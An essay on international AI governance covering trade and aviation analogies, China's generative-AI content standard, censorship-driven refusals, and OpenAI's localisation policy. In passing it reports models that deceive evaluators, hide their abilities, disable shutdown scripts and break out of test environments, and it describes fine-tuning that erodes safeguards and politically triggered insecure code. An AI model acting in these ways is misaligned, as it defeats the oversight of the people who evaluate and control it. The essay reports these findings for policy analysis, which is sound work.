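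In 2003 the EU changed course and used Article 5.7 to defend its provisional ban on the five hormones. In 2007 the European Food Safety Authority found that nobody knew whether hormone residues added to the cancer risk from red meat. The ban was still provisional when Johnson wrote in 2014, so the "reasonable time" for a review can be very long. A rule like Article 5.7 would probably cover frontier AI most of the time. It lets a government act before it has proof, but the government's duty to keep looking for evidence needs a firm deadline, or a provisional measure can become permanent by neglect.

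### Common standards in the air

An airliner may cross several countries in a day, and its crew has to understand the controllers in each. Governments therefore agreed in 1944 on the Chicago Convention, which still governs civil aviation. The treaty set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states, which adopts common standards on matters such as pilot licences, airworthiness and air traffic control.

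Even these standards allow for national differences. Under Article 38 of the Convention, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO immediately. If ICAO amends a standard and a state does not change its own rules to match, the state has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs the other members. American controllers, for example, give air pressure in inches of mercury, while most other countries use hectopascals. The difference does little harm if pilots know about it, but a pilot who confuses the two units may fly at the wrong height.

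Unlike the food agreement, Article 38 does not require a risk assessment. The pressure to comply comes from other members. Under Article 33, they must recognise a state's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if its requirements are at least as strict as the ICAO minimum. A state can set weaker rules, but other members may then refuse to let its airlines fly to their countries.

ICAO audits national authorities because notification depends on honesty, and a government that never inspects its airlines is unlikely to report that. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Auditors examine a state's laws and its ability to supervise airlines, airports and aircraft, and ICAO publishes the results. ICAO can also help a state fix the problems, but only its members can ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration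 separately assesses whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States if it does not. China and the EU have related policies.

A state can also act without waiting for an audit. In 2015, after a Russian charter flight from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert, Britain stopped all flights between the UK and that airport. Other governments can consider such a decision and decide for themselves whether to do the same.

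### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues, twelve authors of whom two worked at Microsoft, want to regulate civilian AI in much the same way. They also draw on the international bodies for shipping and money laundering, which audit states too. Their plan has five steps:

1. Countries with leading AI industries set up regulators at home and help other countries to do the same.
2. A group of countries founds an International AI Organization, which works with national regulators on minimum standards.
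3. Each country writes the standards into its own law. In the authors' example it would license the development and release of models above a compute threshold (they suggest 10^24 FLOP), the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
4. The organisation audits each country and certifies it if its laws meet the standards and its regulator can reliably enforce them. It does not certify companies or models.
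5. Participating countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries.

The main incentive to take part is access to markets. If most large economies took part, a country with an AI industry would find it very hard to stay out. A poor country could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf instead of building an expensive regulator. Countries with leading developers could keep foreign inspectors out of their laboratories, since their own regulators would deal with the companies.

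The paper also suggests a stronger version, in which a country must adopt the trade restrictions to be certified. International agreements often fail because each government would rather let others punish violators. Under this version, the punishment would already be in each certified country's law, and a government would have to change the law to avoid imposing it.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in the plan. Software is harder to stop at a border than goods are. The stronger version might fail if a few large markets left. The major powers disagree more about AI than about aviation, and some might use the audits to learn what their rivals can do. Keeping inspectors away from companies reduces that danger but also makes it harder to tell whether a national regulator is doing its job.

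A more basic difficulty is that exclusion works best against countries that would lose more from it than the countries excluding them. The United States can bar a small country's airlines with little harm to itself. But most of the leading AI developers are in a few large countries, and customers abroad depend on them. Few governments seem likely to refuse all products made with American AI because an auditor had found fault with the US government. The plan would probably work better at keeping risky development from moving to small, lax countries than at disciplining the countries where most of it takes place now.

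When regulators reject a whole country, as food regulators sometimes do, they penalise its careful companies along with the careless ones and invite political pressure. *EU to ban Brazilian meat imports from September* (Euronews, 2026) reports that an EU committee voted in May 2026 to remove Brazil from the list of countries that meet European food safety standards, because of antimicrobials that farmers use to make animals grow. Brazilian meat was also central to opposition to the EU's new trade agreement with four South American countries, as Corlin (2026) notes in *EU suspension of Brazilian meat comes into force despite ongoing talks*. The health concern may be sincere, but Brazilian exporters have some reason to doubt it. An AI organisation would face the same suspicion whenever it refused a certificate to a commercial rival of its leading members.

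### Where the comparisons break down

The food agreement covers measures that protect life or health "within the territory of the Member", on the assumption that a country's rules mostly protect its own people. For food, that assumption is usually reasonable. If Canada allows hormones in beef production and Europe bans them, Canadians eat the treated beef and Europeans can stop it at the port. One exception is heavy use of antibiotics on farms, which can breed resistant bacteria that spread abroad. But most food rules can differ by country under the first of the four tests, which is whether the harm stays inside the country.

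For this reason the agreement restrains only countries that are too strict. A government with no food safety rules could comply with it. With frontier AI, other countries have more to fear from lax rules. If someone uses a model from a lax country to make a pathogen, a stricter country cannot protect itself by banning the model, because the pathogen can still cross the border. Yet AI rules are already attracting the sort of complaint that the food agreement was written to handle. According to the American campaign group Public Citizen, the US government's 2026 report on trade barriers lists the EU's AI Act and the AI rules of five other jurisdictions.

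Letting countries choose their own level of protection against dangerous capabilities therefore makes sense only above a common minimum. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends that like-minded countries set safety thresholds among themselves, because thresholds reflect "risk appetite and values", and that the United States and China work together on matters such as incident response plans. This is realistic about what governments will sign, but it lets countries outside the group set their own thresholds, even though their models could endanger everyone.

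Aviation is closer to frontier AI in this respect, because a badly maintained aircraft endangers people in every country it flies to. But an aircraft has to land, so a country can remove the danger from its own airspace by refusing the airline permission. Refusing an AI product mainly puts pressure on a foreign government, because people can use the model over the internet, and border authorities can't keep its parameters out once someone has copied them.

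Aviation regulators also know much more than AI regulators about what goes wrong. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators have studied crashes and near misses for decades. If a certain kind of failure does not occur in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10 million flights without the failure, that limit is about 3 in 10 million. After 50 releases of frontier models without a catastrophe, the limit is about 6 percent per release, which would be an appalling risk. Even that limit applies only if the next model is like the previous 50, and developers are trying to make it more capable. Regulators of frontier AI have to rely on evaluations instead, so they would be setting minimum standards with much weaker evidence than ICAO has.

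Parts of the aviation system would still work for AI without accident data. Governments could agree to tell one another where their rules fall short of a common standard, for instance if they do not require tests for biological capabilities before release. This would cost little and need no new enforcement body, but the common standard would have to exist first. Auditors could check whether a regulator has qualified staff and receives test results, even while experts disagree about what the results mean. Whether countries should accept one another's tests, known as mutual recognition, is a separate question.

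The food rule might also be useful if governments reversed the burden of proof. In the hormones case, the stricter side had to produce a risk assessment. When lax rules endanger other countries, it would be fairer to ask the country that wants to go below the common standard for evidence that this is safe. That country would also hold the evidence, or could demand it from its own developers, so it would no longer benefit from secrecy. But safety is harder to demonstrate than danger, because tests that find nothing alarming may have been too weak.

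## China's standard for generative AI and the limits of national content rules

Food and aviation rules deal mostly with physical harm, which every government wants to prevent, but China's national standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, deals mostly with speech, where governments disagree about what counts as harm. The standard quantifies almost everything, so readers can see in detail how a government turns political values into an engineering test.

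### The 31 risks

The 31 risks in the standard's appendix fall into five groups. CSET's translation gives these minimums for the keywords and test questions that a provider must prepare:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
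| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, nationality, gender, age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, danger to health | None | 20 |
| Needs of special services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for instance in medicine | None | 20 |

The standard lists under "socialist core values" both the promotion of terrorism, which almost every government opposes, and harm to the national image, which could cover any unflattering truth. The last item is any other content that Chinese law prohibits, so the list is open-ended.

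*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, concluded that political censorship was the standard's bottom line. The final version supports that reading, because political risks get the most keywords.

### Filtering the data and testing the answers

Before collecting training data, a provider samples each source, such as a website, and may not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That mainly means content showing any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The provider samples again after collection and applies the same limit. Because the limit applies to the whole source, a provider must exclude an entire news site if 6 percent of its articles contain such content. The standard allows foreign data in a "reasonable" combination with domestic data but gives no ratio.

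The provider then filters what it has collected. In an assessment, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries. The minimums for the separate risks add up to only 2,500, so the provider decides what most of the list covers. For the trained model, the provider writes three banks of questions:

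| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to produce risky answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

The pass marks are averages over many topics, so a model can fail completely on one topic and still pass. Suppose the main bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on separatism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 questions on separatism. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all 25 and acceptable answers to the rest would score 97.5 percent. It could also pass the refusal test, where the minimum of 20 questions on separatism makes up only 4 percent of a bank of 500.

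### A political question and an ordinary one

The standard contains no sample questions, so this section uses two invented ones: "What happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989?" and "How does the National People's Congress pass a law?"

Web pages about soldiers killing protesters in 1989 would probably count as harming the national image or undermining social stability, so the filters should remove them, and would exclude entire sites that have many such pages. Pages about parliamentary procedure would mostly stay. The model would therefore have much less information about 1989 even before developers train it to refuse anything.

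The Tiananmen question belongs in the test bank of questions the model should refuse. If assessors draw 300 questions from that bank, the model must decline at least 285. The question about the Congress belongs in the bank of questions the model should answer, which must cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Of 300 questions drawn from this bank, the model may decline at most 15.

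That limit on refusals does not protect frank answers. A plain account of how a bill moves through the National People's Congress should pass, but if the model added that the Communist Party settles the outcome beforehand, a tester might mark the answer as harmful to the national image. The standard also calls for providers to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception", which is a questionable measure of accuracy for a political question.

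After launch, the service screens what users type. Someone who keeps asking about 1989 may temporarily lose access, under rules the provider must announce. Filters can also act on answers. A reader of Bit Wise's article described DeepSeek starting to answer a sensitive question and then deleting the whole reply.

Developers run nearly all of these tests themselves. People in the industry told Bit Wise that almost nobody hired an outside agency. Bit Wise also noted that the draft did not require testers to try to trick the model. But the authorities run their own tests before a service opens to the public. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says provincial regulators often want better scores than the standard requires. It recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions in the main bank and a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. So the standard's numbers are probably closer to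 a minimum than to what officials accept in practice.

### The technical requirements

The keyword library, refusal rates and limits on training data are content rules, but the standard also contains some technical safety requirements. Providers must audit their code, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), watch for malicious instructions in users' input, and keep the systems that train a model separate from those that serve the public. They must also reassess the model after an important update, although the standard does not define "important".

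These duties include hardly any numerical requirements. To check for backdoors, for instance, an assessor looks for a technical plan and for records showing that the provider carried it out. A provider with a poor detection method and good records could pass. Officials can count refusal rates, by contrast, which suggests that the drafters cared most about refusals.

A few requirements serve both purposes, such as the rule that a model running on a phone must receive new keywords and security patches whenever the phone is online. Other provisions, such as consent for the use of personal data, apply ordinary privacy or copyright law to AI.

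None of this measures a dangerous capability. TC260's earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which became the basis of the national standard, did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the risk that someone might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Bit Wise noticed that the draft national standard of May 2024 had dropped this passage, and the final text does not restore it.

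Losing the passage made little practical difference, because it came with no test or pass mark. Instructions for a weapon might also still count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. But a provider can meet every requirement in GB/T 45654-2025 without finding out whether its model could help anyone make a pathogen.

### Where China deals with catastrophic risks

It would be wrong to conclude that Chinese officials ignore these risks. They discuss them in other documents, which are not binding.

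*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released in September 2025. The framework warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it proposed keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training. To address loss of human control, it suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, though it did little more than call for better assessment of them.

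Sheehan and Singer think the framework was written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, because its first version had already led to domestic standards. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. But Sheehan and Singer point out that China's binding AI rules have focused mainly on political content, and they expect that to continue.

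TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further and describes models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and disable the scripts meant to shut them down. It mentions models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get better scores. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. Yet it calls promoting innovation the first priority. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

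In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework that is closer to a testing regime. It has two kinds of threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a model approaching a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight, while crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on its development or release. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful agents, and the framework names question sets for testing a model's biological knowledge.

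The laboratory then tested existing models against the thresholds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line in any of seven areas. Most reached the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. But in August 2026, Concordia AI announced in *AI Safety in China* that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

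Official concern has grown too. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

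China therefore has a detailed test for speech, backed by a licensing process, but mostly voluntary guidance for catastrophic risks. Under the four tests, these priorities are backwards for other countries, which have much more reason to care whether a Chinese model can help build a weapon than whether it will discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests with a user in Chengdu. They could ask China to make its dangerous-capability tests binding without asking it to change any of its political keywords.

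### Content rules in Germany and the United States

Democracies also have content rules. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison for publicly denying, approving of or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way likely to disturb the public peace. The law makes exceptions for purposes such as teaching, research and art. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1994 that Holocaust denial is a demonstrably false statement of fact, which freedom of opinion does not protect.

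The German judges have also set limits. In 2018 they let stand the conviction of Ursula Haverbeck, a well-known Holocaust denier. In a separate case they overturned a man's conviction for playing down Nazi crimes, because the lower courts had not shown that his statements threatened the peace. It is less clear how the offence applies to chatbots, because the law deals with public statements by people and a chatbot usually answers one person in private.

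On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms may have to pay the cost of taking its model out of service. The order does not restrict what private customers buy, and companies can show compliance partly by disclosing things such as the model's standing instructions.

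The order is not very neutral itself, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. It may also affect people outside government, because a developer that finds it cheaper to maintain one model than two may give everyone the version that satisfies federal buyers.

### Applying the speech test

Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires a restriction on speech to have a clear basis in law, serve one of the aims the article lists, and be necessary and proportionate. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the test does not bind China.

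The Chinese standard does not clearly meet any of the three conditions. People cannot tell from a phrase like "harming the national image" what they may say, and users cannot look up the keywords. Even the rules for developers are sometimes hard to find. CSET (2025) reported that China had finalised two companion standards, on training data and annotation, in April 2025, but that CSET had seen no public copy of either by December. Protecting a country's image is not among the aims the Covenant lists. National security and public order are, but it is hard to see how a student threatens either by asking about an event in 1989.

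Other items on the Chinese list could pass the test, including a precise rule against inciting ethnic hatred or promoting terrorism and one that protects private information. The test has to be applied to each item separately, because a foreign government that condemned the whole standard as censorship would also be condemning some rules of its own.

Germany's law is public and fairly precise, and independent courts review how prosecutors use it. The necessity condition is harder to meet. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states may not impose general bans on mistaken opinions about the past. Yet in 1996 it accepted France's conviction of the academic Robert Faurisson for Holocaust denial, because his statements were likely to strengthen antisemitism. The German law is therefore easier to justify when it protects people from hatred than if it punishes a falsehood merely for being false.

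A chatbot rule modelled on the German law would also be much narrower than the Chinese one. It would stop the model from asserting that the Holocaust did not happen, but a user could still ask what deniers claim and why they are wrong. A model that refuses the Tiananmen question does not let users discuss the subject with it at all.

The American order restricts speech least, because a government that chooses its own software does not stop anyone else from using a different model. But the order is imprecise, so officials have to decide which judgements are "ideological", and a company that depends on federal contracts may remove more than the order requires, to be safe.

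### Sovereignty and consent

The Chinese government has argued for years that every state has the right to govern its own part of the internet, a principle it calls cyber sovereignty. The argument is reasonable when applied to AI. A chatbot's remarks about national history mostly affect people in that country, and they depend on memories that outsiders may not share. Germany has a special reason to forbid Holocaust denial, and Germans recognized that reason without international guidance. Many countries would also prefer that companies in California not decide what their citizens read about religion or politics.

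A government does not speak for all its citizens, an objection that also weakened the argument from pluralism. A Uyghur who wants to ask about detention camps, or a parent whose child died in Tiananmen Square, never agreed to the keyword list, and the list does not express their values.

Defenders of the rule point out that no law has everyone's consent. Germany enforces Section 130 against German Holocaust deniers who did not agree to it. But they may campaign to repeal the law and challenge it in court. China's censorship restricts criticism of the government, including by citizens who think the censorship has gone too far. Such a rule removes people's means of withdrawing their consent, so their silence is not evidence that they agree.

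The other reply is that many Chinese people support controls on information for the sake of stability. They may well do so, but surveys are hard to interpret in a country where criticism can be risky, and people cannot easily judge the value of information they have never seen. Majority support would not settle the matter anyway, because freedom of speech is mainly useful to people whom the majority would like to silence.

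On rules about political criticism, the objection seems stronger to me than either reply, but this does not mean that other states should force China to change those rules.

Walzer sets the threshold for forcible interference at a threat to innocent people's lives and liberties abroad, and a chatbot that declines to discuss history falls far short of it. Foreign governments can criticise China's content rule, publish the information the chatbot withholds and still cooperate with China on testing for weapons risks.

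### Refusals that travel abroad

China's content rules are likely to affect what models refuse to answer in other countries, although the case for sovereignty assumes that a content rule affects only the country that made it. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not require a developer to censor answers for a user in Brazil. But the standard applies its 90 percent pass mark to "original content", the model's output before any outside filter processes it. A developer therefore has to train the model itself to avoid forbidden answers, and anyone who downloads the model gets that training with it.

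Several groups have measured how often Chinese models refuse questions as a result. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek refused 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while the GPT and Llama models refused less than 3 percent. The Chinese models also refused more often when the questions were in English. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools, reported in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 refused about 85 percent of 1,360 prompts. Promptfoo deliberately chose sensitive subjects, so its figure is weak evidence of how often the model refuses in everyday use.

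*R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) studied refusals that remain when people run DeepSeek-R1 on their own computers, outside the company's filters. The US government's evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated official Chinese narratives more often than American models did. None of these studies shows that GB/T 45654-2025 caused the behaviour, since DeepSeek released R1 ten months before the standard took effect. But the 2024 document the standard is based on already defined a model's output in the same way.

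In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write software and varied irrelevant details about the customer. The code had serious vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time when the request contained no political details, and 27 percent of the time when the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike could only guess at the cause, and it found the effect in one model. If other researchers confirm the effect, a content rule will have caused a technical failure that users abroad could not detect by asking the model about politics.

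For most foreign users the harm is modest, because they can ask another model about Tiananmen Square. Developers can also remove many of the refusals from an open-weight model. The American company Perplexity did so in February 2025 and named its version of R1 "1776". A school or small business that builds on a cheap Chinese model may not know it needs to do this, or may lack the skill.

China could keep its rule at home and reduce the spillover by applying the pass marks to the finished service, including its filters. Developers could then leave political refusals out of the models they publish. Alibaba argued for a similar approach in 2024, with fewer controls on training data and more on output. But people in China can download published models too, and a government that wants to censor a subject may prefer a model that was never trained on it.

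## One chatbot adapted to many countries: OpenAI's localisation policy

Chinese developers build one government's political rules into models that people use all over the world. By contrast, many governments want OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, to make its model suit their own laws and customs. In May 2025, OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme and promised citizens a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). On 6 February 2026, it set out the limits on such adaptation in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026).

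### What may change and what may not

A country's version may use the local language and accent, follow the national curriculum, comply with local law and reflect cultural norms. Much of this concerns cultural defaults, meaning how a model behaves in matters where societies differ and the user has given no instruction. For instance, a chatbot that helps to plan a wedding has to assume roughly how many guests will come and who will pay.

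Localisation may not change the red-line principles in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. These principles apply to every deployment. OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms such as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It will not let anyone use them for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. It also promises to protect users' privacy.

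OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers. Users should have easy access to reliable safety-critical information. Localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". If the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, it must state in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing that information. It must also identify anything it adds.

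How well the red lines protect a rule depends on its rank in the Spec. In the October 2025 version, nobody can override the highest rules, but users can switch off "user-level" defaults by asking (OpenAI, 2025). Guidelines rank lowest, and even hints in the conversation can override them. In consumer products, localisation may not override anything above a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

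| Rule | Rank | Can localisation override it in consumer ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Give no help with biological weapons | Red line for all deployments | No |
| Treat controversial subjects objectively | User level | Only to comply with the law |
| Do not avoid a topic because it is controversial | Guideline | Yes |

The last row is surprising because a localised ChatGPT could refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square without breaking the red line on localisation. The Spec illustrates the row's guideline with a chatbot that makes this refusal, which China's content standard requires. The February policy's promise about the balance of facts should still prevent ChatGPT from refusing.

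The consumer promises also have a large gap. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, developers who build on its models and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles. OpenAI points out that anyone can still use the consumer version, but this is little help to a pupil whose school blocks it.

OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version adds guidance on social norms, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), compares the old and new texts and finds the red lines unchanged.

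### The Estonian pilot

The policy names one pilot, in Estonian schools. Under the national AI Leap programme, the government planned to train teachers before giving students access to AI tools, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. OpenAI (2026) reported that by May 2026 ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. The adaptation seems technically modest, since OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes prompts customised to Estonian teaching and culture.

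Estonia also negotiated terms unrelated to culture. The Innovator reports that OpenAI and Google may not train their models on student data and must store the programme's data in agreed data centres. Officials had talked to the French developer Mistral, whose product was not yet what they wanted, and remained open to other European suppliers. A government that can switch suppliers can more easily enforce its terms.

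Most of this adaptation is easy to defend. If a student asks for help with an essay on photosynthesis, the chatbot can teach the same biology while using the terms in the Estonian syllabus and asking guiding questions instead of writing the essay.

History is more delicate. More than a quarter of Estonia's people speak Russian as their first language. Suppose a student from a Russian-speaking family in Narva asks what happened in Tallinn in September 1944, when the Red Army drove out the Germans. Soviet textbooks called this a liberation, while Estonian schools teach that it began a second Soviet occupation. The evidence supports the Estonian account, so ChatGPT should give that account in every country, though it can also explain why some families remember the event differently. The policy would not allow ChatGPT to follow a ministry's curriculum that contradicted the evidence.

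The language a chatbot answers in is a cultural default. Estonia is moving its Russian-language schools to teaching in Estonian, and a chatbot would support that policy by answering in Estonian unless the student asks for another language. Refusing to explain a difficult idea in Russian, however, would be a restriction.

OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford are running a 12-month randomised trial with about 20,000 upper-secondary students to find out how AI affects learning. Asking the Estonian and global versions of the chatbot the same few hundred questions on history and politics, and publishing the differences in their answers, would cost much less.

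### A request for silence about an opposition party

On the day OpenAI published its policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) described a harder case. OpenAI was working with G42, a company chaired by the brother of the UAE's president, on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. Someone who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would still offer the global version there, with notices where Emirati law prohibits certain content. An investment firm that G42 backs had bought into OpenAI a few months earlier, so OpenAI has more than one reason to satisfy this customer.

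The UAE does not allow political parties. Suppose instead that a country has competitive elections and its government wants ChatGPT not to discuss a lawful opposition party.

If a minister asks OpenAI to have its chatbot leave out a political party before an election, and no law requires the omission, OpenAI's rules require it to refuse. The exception for legal compliance does not apply, and the omission would change the balance of facts and erode participation in civic processes.

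The government might then pass a law that forbids chatbots to discuss the party. The exception would seem to apply, and anyone who asked about the party would learn that OpenAI had removed the information because of this law. The government might ban this notice too, because it draws attention to the censorship, and the policy does not cover that case.

The red line on civic participation, however, applies to all deployments and has no exception for local law. Its plain meaning requires OpenAI to defy the law or withdraw the product. It could also be read more narrowly, as only stopping people from actively turning the model against voters, which would let the model stay silent about the party. OpenAI has a reason to prefer the narrower reading because it has revenue at stake, so it should state in advance which reading it means. The law would also fail the test in Article 19(3) unless the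 government could name a threat that silence about the party would prevent.

Finally, the government might ask for silence only in the version it buys for schools and ministries. The promises about objectivity and notices are optional in that version, so only the civic red line clearly rules this out.

Omissions can also be hard to see. A voter who asks which parties want lower taxes might get a list of three when there are four. In consumer ChatGPT, the answer should include a notice of the omission, but if it doesn't, only someone who already knows about the fourth party can tell it is missing.

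### How developers change a default

OpenAI can adapt a model to a country in several ways, which pose different risks to safeguards unrelated to culture.

The simplest method is a system instruction, which is text that the company places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It might tell the model to use the Estonian grading scale, for example. This doesn't change the trained model, and the company can correct a mistake within minutes. But a badly worded instruction can have wide effects. A model told to defer to the health ministry may repeat the ministry's false reassurance about contaminated water. Users can also sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions. OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Outsiders will find it hard to check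 whether the company keeps this promise, because under the Spec a model keeps the text of its instructions private by default.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on selected examples. It suits dialects, which are hard to capture in a list of instructions. According to Albergotti, OpenAI uses it to adapt ChatGPT to local markets because training a new model for each would cost too much.

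It is also the method most likely to damage other safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a general set of harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from about one in twenty to almost a third. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming. Both models are obsolete, and a careful developer would mix in examples that preserve the safeguards, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the risk today. But they do show that training on one subject can affect others. Training on political content may have had this effect on DeepSeek, which CrowdStrike found wrote less secure code for customers in Tibet.

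With retrieval, the system looks up documents in a chosen collection and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. This works well for laws and school syllabuses, which change often, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. But in 2025 Bang An and colleagues found that retrieval made several models less safe even when the documents were harmless. For one small Llama model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent.

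The choice of documents can also keep the opposition party out of the chatbot's answers, without any instruction to hide it, if the collection contains only state media. Every answer may be faithful to its sources, and the company could argue that it had removed nothing and so owed the user no notice.

Because all of these methods can have side effects, a developer should repeat its safety tests on each national version, in the languages people there use. OpenAI says its set of prompts for checking models against the Model Spec contains 596 prompts for 225 areas of focus, or fewer than three per area on average. That may be enough to reveal a general decline, but it would probably miss a model's silence about one party in one country.

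### Whose values models express

There would be less reason to localise a model that had no cultural leaning. Researchers usually test for one by giving models questions from international opinion surveys and comparing the models' answers with people's answers.

Early studies found that language models leaned towards Western views. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compiled 2,556 survey questions and found that their model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they told the model to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers moved closer to that country's opinions but sometimes relied on stereotypes. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a cultural map of 107 countries and territories, and all five landed near English-speaking and Protestant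 European countries. Naming a country in the instructions to the newer models improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of the countries and territories.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeated this work with more models and again found a Western bias. It separates three sources of variation in the answers: chance when a model gets the same question more than once, the wording of the prompt, and differences between models that may reflect culture. If one model scores 0.6 on a scale of secular values and another scores 0.4, but rewording the prompt moves the first model's score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the gap between the two models is weak evidence of a cultural difference.

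*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) is more sceptical about the whole method. In its experiments, results changed with the format of the question, agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict agreement on others, and models responded erratically to instructions to adopt a culture's perspective. These findings cast doubt on precise rankings of models by culture, but less on the broad Western lean found repeatedly in different studies.

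*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 31,500 queries to three models from different parts of the world, then fine-tuned them on the kinds of people whose answers they had matched worst. The human answers came from the World Values Survey, which interviewed 93,728 people in 64 countries. All the queries used the same question, about how important God is in a person's life. Repeating a question averages out random variation, but it cannot show whether a model shares a country's views on other subjects, such as divorce. The study left out other questions partly because models might refuse to answer them, but cultural defaults may matter most on those subjects.

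National averages can mislead too. If half a country rates the importance of God at 1 and the other half at 10, the average is 5.5, though nobody gave an answer close to that. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore compares models with individual Europeans, accounting for their social backgrounds as well as their countries. It uses 53 questions on values and opinions, and weights the results so that populous countries don't dominate.

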